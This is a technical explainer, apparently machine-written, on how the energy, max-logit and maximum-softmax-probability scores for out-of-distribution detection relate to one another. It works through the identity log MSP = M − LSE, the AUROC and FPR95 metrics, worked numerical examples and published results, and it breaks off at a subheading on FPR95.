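# How the energy, max-logit and maximum softmax probability scores are related

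## What are the three scores, and how is a detector built from them judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. An ordinary image classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, will therefore assign a picture of an apple to one of those ten, and it may give that wrong class a high probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical model that keeps issuing confident diagnoses in difficult cases that it should pass to a human.

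A detector lets a classifier decline to answer. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, says the combined system has to decide whether the input's true label is one of the classifier's known classes and, if it is, name the right class. Inputs from the known classes are in-distribution (ID), whatever the picture looks like, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier that has a dog class.

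Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others, and benchmarks usually report them in two groups, near-OOD and far-OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of a bottle from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 other classes, is near-OOD because it shows an everyday object, as the training images do, and both datasets come from the same larger collection of web images. A house number from SVHN, a dataset of digits photographed in the street, is far-OOD because it differs from the training images in both content and low-level image statistics. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" therefore partly means "hard to detect" for ImageNet, and can't explain why a dataset is hard.

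### From logits to scores

A classifier with K classes ends its computation with K real numbers, one per class, which can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. These are the logits, z_1 to z_K, and the class with the largest logit, M, is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), also known as softmax confidence, is the largest of these probabilities, exp(M) divided by the sum. MaxLogit is M itself, without the softmax. The third score uses the denominator alone. Its natural logarithm is the log-sum-exp of the logits:

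LSE = log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The word "energy" comes from statistical physics, by way of energy-based models, which assign each input a single number that is lower for data like the model's training data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of pairing the input with class k as −z_k. The Gibbs distribution, which gives lower-energy states higher probability, is then exactly the softmax. The free energy of the input is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so E = −LSE. Their general formula also includes a temperature T, a constant that divides all the logits; the definitions above use T = 1.

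A classifier with four classes might output the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 65.71. The four probabilities are therefore 0.831, 0.112, 0.041 and 0.015, and the logarithm of the sum is 4.185.

| Score | Formula | Value for (4, 2, 1, 0) | Possible values | Label in OpenOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | exp(M) / exp(LSE) | 0.831 | 1/K to 1 | MSP |
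| MaxLogit | M | 4 | any real number | MLS |
| Energy score | LSE = −E | 4.185 | any real number | EBO |

Anyone with access to an existing classifier's logits can compute each of the three scores in one line of code, without retraining the classifier.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP as a detector in October 2016 because a classifier tends to give its top class a higher probability on inputs it classifies correctly than on misclassified or OOD ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced MaxLogit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, first posted in November 2019 and later revised. In the revised version, they motivate it by noting that a classifier with hundreds of similar classes spreads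 its probability among those that look alike, so a familiar image can have a low MSP. Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in October 2020 because softmax confidence can be arbitrarily high for inputs far from the training data, whereas free energy, they argue, tracks how probable the input itself is.

These papers use different sign conventions, which often causes confusion. Liu and colleagues use "energy score" for E, which is low for familiar inputs, but compare −E with the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues negate the largest logit to get an anomaly score, which is higher for less familiar inputs. The generic score in OpenOOD also rises as inputs become less familiar. From here on, a higher score always means a more familiar input. MSP, M and LSE already follow this convention, so "energy score" always means LSE, and "free energy" means its negative, E.

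### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Choosing a threshold τ turns a score into a detector, which accepts an input as ID if its score is above τ and rejects it otherwise. Liu and colleagues set τ from ID data alone, so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs. This is practical because the operator of a classifier has plenty of ID data and seldom knows in advance what OOD inputs will arrive.

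Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If ID inputs far outnumber OOD inputs, a detector that accepts everything will be right nearly all the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel raise this problem before turning to other metrics. Later comparisons of the three scores mostly use two metrics. A toy test set with five ID and four OOD inputs can show how they work. Two invented scores, score A and score B, agree on the ID inputs and differ on the OOD inputs.

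| | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Score A | 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.9, 4.2 | 7.2, 5.0, 3.8, 2.6 |
| Score B | 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.9, 4.2 | 9.5, 3.8, 2.6, 1.1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The toy set has 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. Under score A, the top three ID inputs score above all four OOD inputs, the fourth (6.9) scores above three and the last (4.2) scores above two, which makes 17 wins out of 20 and an AUROC of 85%. A tie would count as half a win, following the formula in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025). Random scores give 50% on average and perfect separation gives 100%.

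FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, uses only one threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, the detector has to accept all five to reach 95%, which puts τ slightly below 4.2. Two of the four OOD inputs under score A (7.2 and 5.0) are above that, so FPR95 is 50%. In a realistic test set, the detector rejects some ID inputs at this threshold. OpenOOD tests its CIFAR-10 classifiers on 9,000 ID images, so the 450 with the lowest scores are rejected.

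Score B does worse on AUROC. Its one very high OOD value, 9.5, is above all five ID values, so only 15 of the 20 pairs are ordered correctly, or 75%. But only that one OOD input passes the threshold, so FPR95 is 25%, half of what it is under score A. The two metrics rank the scores in opposite orders, and neither ranking is wrong. AUROC covers all thresholds, while FPR95 depends heavily on where the lowest ID scores fall. If the lowest ID value under score A had been 7.0 instead of 4.2, AUROC would have risen by five points, to 90%, and FPR95 would have halved, to 25%.

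Published FPR95 figures need careful comparison because papers define the metric in two ways. Liu and colleagues use the definition above, with ID inputs as the positives, as does recent work such as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as the positives. They set the threshold so that the detector catches a given percentage of OOD inputs, then measure the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, uses the same reversed definition, and Zhang and colleagues also treat OOD as the positive class.

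Score B is better than score A under the first definition of FPR95 but much worse under the second. To catch all four OOD inputs with score A, the detector must reject everything up to 7.2, including two of the five ID inputs, which is a false-alarm rate of 40%. With score B it must reject everything up to 9.5, including all five ID inputs, which is a rate of 100%. AUROC is the same whichever group is treated as positive, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of every score leaves each pairwise comparison unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show. From here on, FPR95 refers to the first definition, the share of OOD inputs accepted.

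### Only the order of the inputs matters

Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores. AUROC depends on which of two inputs scores higher, and FPR95 takes its threshold from the ID scores, so the threshold changes with them. Let g be a strictly increasing function, and replace each score s by g(s). Since s(a) > s(b) exactly when g(s(a)) > g(s(b)), the order of the inputs stays the same, and a detector with threshold g(τ) on the new scores accepts the same inputs as the old detector did with τ. For example, doubling every score in the toy table, or adding 100 to each, changes neither AUROC nor FPR95.

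The logarithm is strictly increasing, so the MSP and log MSP are the same detector. For the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 the MSP is 0.831 and its logarithm is −0.185. A threshold of 0.5 on the MSP corresponds to −0.693 on log MSP, and the input passes in both cases. (The equivalence assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic an MSP within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1, and inputs that a careful computation of log MSP would still separate become ties.)

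The overall level of a score therefore doesn't affect how well it detects. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed images of random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average MSP of 91%, which is far too high to be read as the chance that the noise was a digit. The AUROC on the same test was still 90%, because genuine digits mostly received even higher values.

The shape of a score's distribution is also weak evidence of how well the score detects. Liu and colleagues plot the softmax and energy scores for one network and observe that the softmax scores of ID inputs are concentrated in a narrow spike, while the energy scores spread out smoothly. Rounding aside, the spike itself doesn't make the MSP a worse detector, because a strictly increasing function such as −log(−log MSP) would stretch it out without changing any decision. If energy detects better, it must be because it ranks some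 inputs differently.

Rescaling one score can never do that, but adding a quantity that varies from input to input can. The energy score differs from the largest logit by such a quantity, −log MSP, which is 0.185 for the four logits above and generally different for other inputs.

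## How does each score follow from the other two?

The quantity −log MSP, which separates the energy score from the largest logit, comes straight from the softmax formula, whose denominator is exp(LSE):

MSP = exp(M) / exp(LSE)

Dividing one exponential by another subtracts the exponents:

MSP = exp(M − LSE)

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives the identity that links the three scores:

log MSP = M − LSE

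The identity log MSP = M − LSE holds exactly for any classifier and input. For the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, it gives 4 − 4.185 = −0.185, the log MSP found earlier. Rearranging it gives M = LSE + log MSP and LSE = M − log MSP, so anyone who has stored two of an input's scores can compute the third without the logits.

Programmers use the same relation for a different reason. The exponential of a logit of 1,000 is too large for a computer's ordinary number format, so a naive calculation of LSE fails. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the standard remedy, which is to subtract a constant c from every logit, compute the log-sum-exp and add c back. Choosing c = M makes the largest exponential exactly 1:

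LSE = M + log[exp(z_1 − M) + … + exp(z_K − M)]

The logarithm on the right, D = LSE − M, equals −log MSP. A numerically stable program therefore computes the energy score as the sum of M and D.

### The sign of "energy"

Liu and colleagues write the identity as log MSP = M + E, where E is −LSE, so adding E subtracts LSE. The plus sign also appears in *ETran* (2023), which estimates how well a pretrained model will transfer to a new task, and in *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022), which applies energy to text classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) defines energy without the minus sign, so there log MSP is the max logit minus the energy.

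"Max logit minus energy" is therefore correct for log MSP only if energy means LSE, not free energy. With the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, the free energy E is −4.185, and subtracting it from 4 gives 8.185, which would make the MSP about 3,587. Log MSP can't be positive because a probability can't exceed 1, so any positive result indicates this mistake.

The mistake is harder to spot from detection results alone. M − E equals 2M + D, which ranks inputs in the same order as M + D/2, the average of MaxLogit and the energy score. A program meant to compute softmax confidence would then probably report a plausible AUROC, close to those of the other two scores.

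### The scores as combinations of M and D

M and D make the three scores easy to compare.

| Score | In terms of M and D | If M rises and D stays the same | If D rises and M stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | M | rises | no change |
| log MSP | −D | no change | falls |
| Energy score | M + D | rises | rises |

M measures how strongly the classifier responds to its top class, and D measures how much probability the other classes take. If R is the total probability of the other classes divided by the probability of the top class, then D = log(1 + R). In the running example, the other classes have a total probability of 0.169 and the top class has 0.831, so R is 0.203 and D is 0.185.

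The last column of the table shows the main difference between energy and the MSP. If two inputs have the same largest logit, the one with larger logits for the other classes gets a higher energy score and a lower MSP. For example, the logits (6, 0, 0) and (6, 6, 0) both have a MaxLogit of 6. The second input counts as more familiar under the energy score, which rises from 6.005 to 6.694, but less familiar under the MSP, which drops from 0.995 to 0.499.

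When two logits are high, either the high energy score or the low MSP can be correct, and the logits alone aren't enough to tell which. A photograph of a cat beside a dog might produce two high logits in a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a class for each. The input is familiar, so the high energy score is correct. An unknown animal that looks a little like both could produce the same two logits, and then the low MSP is correct.

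### Adding a constant to every logit

Adding a constant c to all of an input's logits multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(c). This factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the probabilities stay the same. M and LSE both increase by c, so their difference D doesn't change. For example, the logits (5, 5, 5) and (−5, −5, −5) both give an MSP of one third, but their energy scores are 6.099 and −3.901.

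If c is the same for every input, each of the three scores ranks the inputs as before. But c can also vary by input. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes this as an extra degree of freedom in the softmax, because adding any value c(x) to all the logits for an input x leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

Marín's (2026) model in *ZeroPoint* chooses one option from a list or abstains if none fits. The usual training losses compare options only with each other for the same input, so adding the same c(x) to every option's energy changes no prediction, loss or gradient, but it does change the free energy by exactly c(x). Marín concludes that detectors that use a threshold on free energy work only because of regularities that training happens to produce.

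He doesn't think a threshold on the MSP is safe either. The softmax divides all the probability among the listed options, so several equally bad options get the same probabilities as several equally good ones. His solution is to add "no option fits" as a further answer and fix its energy at zero for every input, so that the energies can't all shift together.

An extreme choice of c(x) shows how little the classification loss constrains energy. Subtracting M from all the logits of each input leaves a trained classifier's predictions, probabilities and loss unchanged. MaxLogit becomes 0 for every input, so its AUROC is 50%. The energy score becomes D, which orders inputs in exactly the reverse of the MSP, so its AUROC is 100% minus that of the MSP. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets and found an average AUROC of 90.90% for the MSP and 91.88% for energy. The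 subtraction would leave the MSP's average at 90.90% but lower energy's to 9.10%.

Subtracting LSE instead turns the logits into log probabilities, so MaxLogit becomes log MSP. The probabilities sum to 1, so the energy score of every input becomes log 1, which is 0. In a published conference review of the paper by Liu and colleagues, a reviewer suggested checking whether the method still worked with "log score" in place of logits. If "log score" means normalised log probabilities, the method would not work, because every input would have the same energy score. This matters in practice because some software returns log probabilities where a user might expect logits.

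Ordinary training doesn't produce offsets like these. In most classifiers, each logit is a weighted sum of the network's final features, plus a constant, with a separate list of weights for each class. A step of plain gradient descent on the classification loss moves the correct class's weights in one direction and the other classes' weights in the opposite direction, by amounts that cancel exactly, so the sum of all the classes' weights doesn't change. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, moves that sum towards zero. As a result, the average logit ends up close to the same value for every input.

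If the logits average exactly zero, the energy score, LSE, equals the average of −log p_k over all K classes, because each log p_k is z_k − LSE and the z_k terms average to zero. For example, shifting the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 to have a mean of zero gives 2.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75, with an LSE of 2.435. The values of −log p_k are 0.185, 2.185, 3.185 and 4.185, and their average is also 2.435. For a classifier whose logits always average zero, the energy score adds no information to the full list of probabilities, but it depends on all of them, including the very small ones, while the MSP depends only on the largest.

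### Is softmax confidence a "biased" score?

Liu and colleagues use the identity to argue that energy is a better score than the MSP in principle. They start by turning free energy into a probability density over inputs, which at temperature 1 is

log p(x) = LSE − log Z

Z is a normalising constant that is the same for every input, so the energy score ranks inputs exactly as p(x) does. Substituting this into the identity gives

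log MSP = −log p(x) + M − log Z

The maximum logit M varies between inputs and tends to be larger for ID inputs. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" concludes that the shift by M makes the MSP a "biased scoring function" that is no longer proportional to the density and is therefore less reliable for detecting OOD inputs.

Later work often repeats the argument. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes it when summarizing the energy method, and *ETran* gives the density version. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* presents the identity as a "theoretical proof" that energy outperforms softmax. *E-LANG* (2022), a method for routing inputs between two language models, argues similarly against the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is also unaffected by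 a shift.

The algebra doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Written with M and D, −log p(x) is −M − D + log Z. Adding M − log Z leaves −D, which is log MSP. M cancels, so it can't distort the MSP. It also isn't a fault that log MSP isn't proportional to −log p(x), because a score that was proportional to it would be highest for the least probable inputs and would work backwards as a detector.

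The MSP discards M, so it loses useful information if M separates ID from OOD inputs. But energy has a problem too. The MSP works as a detector because ID inputs tend to have a higher MSP, and a higher MSP means a lower D. Energy adds D to M, so it includes a term that tends to be lower for the inputs that should score highest. If including such a term makes a score biased, energy is biased too, and MaxLogit avoids the problem. Whether the information in M outweighs what is lost by adding D depends on the data.

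The example Liu and colleagues use, one CIFAR-10 image and one house number from SVHN, shows the same thing. The MSPs were almost equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. An MSP of 0.99 means that D is about 0.01, so the largest logit for the house number was about 7.10. Nearly all of the gap in energy therefore comes from M, and MaxLogit would have separated the images just as well. The MSP also ranks this pair correctly, and AUROC depends only on ranking.

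#### What the density interpretation adds

Reading LSE as a log density goes back to Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They treat each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised joint probability of the input and a class. Summing these probabilities over the classes gives an unnormalised density for the input, whose logarithm is LSE, and dividing each joint probability by that density gives the softmax. They note that adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes log p(x) but not the classifier's predictions. The density therefore depends on a degree of freedom that classification training does not constrain. Energy is aligned with p(x) because p(x) is defined from it, so the alignment does not show that p(x) resembles the distribution the training images came from.

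Training does give some reason to expect high energy scores on ID inputs. The *Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* credits the energy paper with showing that the usual cross-entropy loss helps to push free energy down on ID data. A simplified calculation shows how. For an input whose correct class is y, the loss is LSE − z_y. Suppose that a small gradient step of size η acts directly on the logits. It raises z_y by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit z_k by ηp_k. To a first approximation, LSE changes by

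η[p_y − (p_1² + … + p_K²)]

The sum of the squared probabilities can't exceed the largest probability, so if the correct class is already the most probable, LSE never falls and almost always rises. With logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, LSE rises by 0.126η.

But the same step raises M by 0.169η and so lowers D by 0.043η. M always rises by at least as much as LSE when the correct class is on top, which means that training pushes up all three scores together on inputs the classifier gets right. The calculation explains why each of them can work as a detector and gives no reason to prefer energy. (A real network changes its weights, not its logits, so a step on one image also affects the logits of others, including OOD images that the loss never sees.)

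Grathwohl's team also trained a network whose LSE was fitted to a density. Their method, JEM, trains one network to classify images and to give its training images a high log p(x). This log p(x) differs from the energy score only by the constant log Z, so the two are equivalent for detection. On a JEM network trained on CIFAR-10, the team reports a higher AUROC for the MSP than for log p(x) on all four OOD sets. JEM should have favoured the energy score if energy detected OOD inputs well because it aligned with the density.

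| OOD set | log p(x), equivalent to energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 67% | 89% |
| Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | 65% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67% | 87% |
| CelebA (faces) | 75% | 79% |

A conference reviewer of the energy paper noticed the discrepancy and asked why energy did so much better there than log p(x) had for JEM. The published version, by Liu and colleagues, compares both JEM scores with energy from an ordinary classifier. Energy's AUROC was 91% on SVHN, 87% on CIFAR-100 and 78% on CelebA, well ahead of JEM's log p(x) on the first two. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ and fitting a density as JEM does is difficult and unstable. Still, energy did better on a network that wasn't trained as a density model than on one that was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that energy works well because it matches the density.

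Even a well-fitted density can be a poor detector. Grathwohl and colleagues include Glow, a generative model that computes its density exactly. Trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 5% on SVHN, which means it gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images almost every time. According to later research described in the survey, this happens because simple images tend to receive high densities whatever the model was trained on.

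Liu and colleagues' own results show that algebra alone can't prove that energy is a better score than the MSP. With their CIFAR-10 classifier, the MSP had a higher AUROC than energy on SVHN (91.89% against 90.96%) and on a dataset of textures (88.50% against 85.22%). Energy had the higher AUROC on the other four datasets. The identity holds on all six, so it can't explain why energy does better on some of them.

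### Which disagreements are possible?

The identity does settle one question about rankings. Take any two inputs, 1 and 2, and write M = LSE + log MSP for each. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

M_1 − M_2 = (LSE_1 − LSE_2) + (log MSP_1 − log MSP_2)

If energy and the MSP both rank input 1 above input 2, both brackets are positive. Their sum is then positive too, so MaxLogit also ranks input 1 higher. Leaving ties aside, MaxLogit therefore agrees with at least one of the other two scores on every pair of inputs.

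If energy and the MSP rank two inputs in opposite orders, the differences in LSE and log MSP between the inputs have opposite signs. The difference in MaxLogit is the sum of these two, so MaxLogit ranks the inputs as energy does if the LSE difference is larger in magnitude, and as the MSP does if the log MSP difference is larger.

Three inputs to a three-class classifier are enough to show every kind of disagreement that remains.

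| Input | Logits | M (MaxLogit) | D | Energy score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9.5, 0 | 10 | 0.474 | 10.474 | 0.622 |
| B | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.005 | 6.005 | 0.995 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 1.099 | 6.099 | 0.333 |

Each score gives a different order from most to least familiar: energy gives A, C, B; MaxLogit gives A, B, C; and the MSP gives B, A, C.

All three scores rank A above C, but they order A and B differently. Energy and MaxLogit rank A first because its largest logit is far above B's. The MSP ranks B first because A's second logit is nearly as large as its first, which makes A's MSP low.

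Energy is the only one of the three scores that ranks C above B. C has the lower maximum logit, 5 against 6, but its three equal logits add 1.099 to its energy score, while B's other logits add only 0.005. This puts C slightly ahead, at 6.099 against 6.005, even though the classifier has no preference among C's classes. Energy reverses MaxLogit's ranking only when the input with the smaller M has a D that is larger by more than the gap in M.

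### Why MaxLogit's AUROC need not lie between the other two

MaxLogit always orders a pair of inputs the same way as at least one of energy and the MSP. Its AUROC can still fall outside the range between theirs, because it can match energy on some pairs and the MSP on others.

When energy and the MSP rank an ID input and an OOD input in the same order, MaxLogit ranks them in that order too. When the two orders differ, one is correct, and MaxLogit can match either. It may therefore rank all, some or none of these pairs correctly.

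Suppose that energy and the MSP each have an AUROC of 90%. Each is wrong on 10% of pairs, so at least one is wrong on at most 20%, and both are right on at least 80%. MaxLogit is right whenever both are, so its AUROC is at least 80%, and the identity allows values up to 100%.

For example, another input, F, has logits (3, 0, 0), which give an M of 3, an energy score of 3.095 and an MSP of 0.909. If A and B are ID and C and F are OOD, there are four ID–OOD pairs. Energy ranks only B and C in the wrong order. The MSP ranks only A and F in the wrong order, because F's other logits are far below its largest, while A has one close to its largest. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 75%. MaxLogit ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 100%.

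Swapping the labels, so that C and F are ID and A and B are OOD, reverses the result. Energy and the MSP now have 25% and MaxLogit has 0%. All three are worse than chance here, but MaxLogit can also come last when all three are better than chance. Adding six easy ID inputs with logits (20, 0, 0), which every score ranks above both OOD inputs, raises energy and the MSP to 81% and MaxLogit to 75%.

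Shijo and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers and averaged each score's AUROC over six OOD datasets. For every classifier, MaxLogit's AUROC was between those of energy and the MSP. With EfficientNetV2, for example, the AUROC was 81.87% for the MSP, 79.06% for MaxLogit and 75.96% for energy.

The results differed for FPR95, where MaxLogit had the lowest rate of the three scores on three of the six classifiers. On the Swin Transformer, for example, it accepted 47.94% of OOD inputs, compared with 48.67% for energy and 54.19% for the MSP.

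The pairwise result doesn't carry over to FPR95 because each score has its own threshold. If an OOD input passes the thresholds on energy and log MSP, its M must be greater than the sum of those two thresholds. MaxLogit's threshold comes from the ID values of M and can be higher than that sum. It tends to be higher when the ID inputs with the lowest energy scores aren't the ones with the lowest MSP, because few ID inputs then score low on both. In that case, MaxLogit can reject an OOD input that both other scores accept.

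## Why do energy and max logit nearly coincide when one logit dominates?

The energy score is M + D, so how closely it agrees with MaxLogit depends on how large D is and how much it varies between inputs. In the stable formula for the log-sum-exp, the top class contributes exp(0), which is 1. Separating that term from the rest gives

D = log[1 + sum over the other classes of exp(z_j − M)]

A class whose logit is 5 below the largest adds exp(−5), or about 0.007, to the sum. If all nine other logits of a ten-class classifier are 5 below the largest, D is about 0.06, and the energy score nearly equals the largest logit.

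### How large can D be?

No logit exceeds M, so each of the other K − 1 terms is greater than 0 and at most 1. The number inside the logarithm is therefore greater than 1 and at most K, which means that

M < LSE ≤ M + log K

D equals log K only when all the logits are equal. Log K is 2.30 for 10 classes and 6.91 for 1,000. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) proves these bounds in one line and calls them well known. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) cites them to justify two versions of its detection score, one starting from MaxLogit and the other from energy.

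Since D is −log MSP, the MSP of an input says exactly how far apart its other two scores are.

| MSP | D | Fewest classes that allow this MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1,000 |

The lead the top logit needs in order to dominate depends on the number of classes, K. For a given lead g, D is largest when all the other logits tie for second place, where it equals log[1 + (K − 1)exp(−g)]. Guaranteeing an MSP of at least 0.99 therefore requires a lead of about 4.6 with 2 classes, 6.8 with 10 and 11.5 with 1,000.

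*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, describes the log-sum-exp as the largest total you can get by adding a weighted average of the logits to the entropy of the weights, where the class weights sum to 1. The softmax probabilities are the weights that give this largest total. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the weight and log K when every class has the same weight. For the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities give an average logit of 3.590 and an entropy of 0.595, which add up to 4.185. The average can never exceed M, so D can never exceed the entropy of the softmax probabilities. D can therefore be large only when those probabilities are spread across classes.

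Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the bounds to explain why MaxLogit and energy behave alike. (Their version includes a temperature T, which changes the upper bound to M + T log K, so the gap closes as T approaches 0.) But the bounds are too loose to explain this for a classifier with many classes. With 1,000 classes, they allow D to vary by up to about 6.9 between inputs, which could easily exceed the differences in M. A high MSP keeps the two scores close for a particular input, whatever the number of classes.

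### Which pairs do the two scores order differently?

Suppose input 1 has a larger maximum logit than input 2. Energy reverses the order if D_2 − D_1 is greater than M_1 − M_2. The difference in D is the logarithm of the ratio between the two MSPs, so the condition can also be written as

MSP_1 / MSP_2 > exp(M_1 − M_2)

Inputs B and C from the earlier table, with logits (6, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5), only just meet this condition. Their maximum logits differ by 1, so the ratio of their MSPs must exceed exp(1), or 2.72, and it is 2.99. If C's logits were all 4.9, the ratio would still be 2.99 but would have to exceed exp(1.1), or 3.00, so energy would keep MaxLogit's order.

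Suppose input 1 has the larger maximum logit. Its MSP is at most 1, so energy can rank input 2 higher only if the MSP of input 2 is below exp(−(M_1 − M_2)). This bound is 0.37 when the maximum logits differ by 1, and 0.14 when they differ by 2. When they differ by 3, it is about 0.05, and an MSP that low is impossible with ten classes but possible with 1,000. If both inputs have an MSP of at least 0.9, energy and max logit rank them in the same order whenever their maximum logits differ by 0.11 or more.

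A large D doesn't cause reversals if it is the same for every input. If a classifier gave every input an MSP of 0.3, the energy score would always be M + 1.20. Energy and MaxLogit would then have the same AUROC and FPR95, even though no class had a majority of the probability. If D varies within a range of width w, energy can reverse the order of two inputs only if their maximum logits differ by less than w.

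D can also vary widely without changing any ranking. Shijo and colleagues write the exponential of the energy score as exp(M) plus a background, the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. If the background is the same for every input, the energy score rises whenever M does. For example, the ten-class logits (1, 0, …, 0) and (6, 0, …, 0) both have a background of 9. D is 1.46 for the first and 0.02 for the second, but the energy scores are 2.46 and 6.02, in the same order as the maximum logits. The two scores rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders only when the input with the smaller M has enough extra background to make up for its smaller exp(M).

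### A bound on the difference in AUROC

*How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) writes AUROC as 1 minus the share of pairs in the wrong order. A pair that energy and MaxLogit order the same way contributes equally to both AUROCs, so only the reversed pairs can make them differ. Ignoring ties,

|AUROC of energy − AUROC of MaxLogit| ≤ share of ID–OOD pairs that energy reverses

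The exact difference in AUROC is the share of pairs that energy corrects minus the share that it spoils. The bound is exact when all the reversals go the same way, as in the earlier example with inputs A, B, C and F, where energy spoils one pair in four and its AUROC is 25 points below MaxLogit's. The bound is far from exact when corrections and mistakes cancel out. Two scores could disagree on a fifth of all pairs and still have the same AUROC, so detectors with equal AUROCs don't necessarily make the same decisions.

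The MSP's AUROC limits how much energy can improve on MaxLogit. MaxLogit always ranks a pair of inputs the same way as energy or the MSP, so when energy and MaxLogit disagree, the MSP agrees with MaxLogit. Switching from MaxLogit to energy can therefore correct only pairs that MaxLogit and the MSP both rank wrongly, and can introduce errors only on pairs that both rank correctly. If the MSP has an AUROC of 90%, it ranks 10% of pairs wrongly, so energy can beat MaxLogit by at most 10 percentage points.

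In a hypothetical example, ID and OOD inputs are paired at random, and the ID input's maximum logit minus the OOD input's is spread evenly from −1 to 9. MaxLogit then has an AUROC of 90%. If one logit dominates for every input, so that every MSP is at least 0.9, energy can reverse the order of only those pairs whose difference is within about 0.11 of zero. About 1% of all pairs lie that close on each side, so energy's AUROC must be between 89% and 91%. With no restriction on the MSP, the same calculation for a 1,000-class classifier gives a range of 21% to 100%.

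Adding D does not necessarily lower the AUROC, even if D tends to be higher for OOD inputs. Chen and Li (2026) show something similar for language models in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*. They study scores for deciding when a model should withhold its answer, and compare the total surprise of an answer's tokens with the average surprise. The logarithm of the total is the logarithm of the average plus the logarithm of the answer's length, just as the energy score is M plus D. In one of their constructed examples, the total detects wrong answers better than the average does, even though right answers tend to be longer than wrong ones and length increases the total.

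Their example also applies to logits, with log length in place of D. Adding 5 to every M makes the numbers easier to read and doesn't change the rankings.

| Inputs | Share of their group | M | D | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, type 1 | 80% | 6.10 | near 0 | 6.10 |
| ID, type 2 | 20% | 4.78 | 1.10 | 5.88 |
| OOD, type 1 | 80% | 5.00 | 0.69 | 5.69 |
| OOD, type 2 | 20% | 6.39 | 1.39 | 7.77 |

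The OOD group's common value of D is higher than the ID group's common value, and its rare value is higher than the ID group's rare value. The MSP has an AUROC of 84%, while MaxLogit has only 64% because it ranks the second type of ID input below every OOD input. Energy moves that type above the common OOD inputs, which corrects the order of 16% of all pairs without misordering any others. This raises the AUROC to 80%, and the gain of 16 points over MaxLogit is the largest possible when the MSP's AUROC is 84%. Group averages of M and D can't show whether D helps, because that depends on which inputs have a high D and how their maximum logits compare.

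#### FPR95 can differ more

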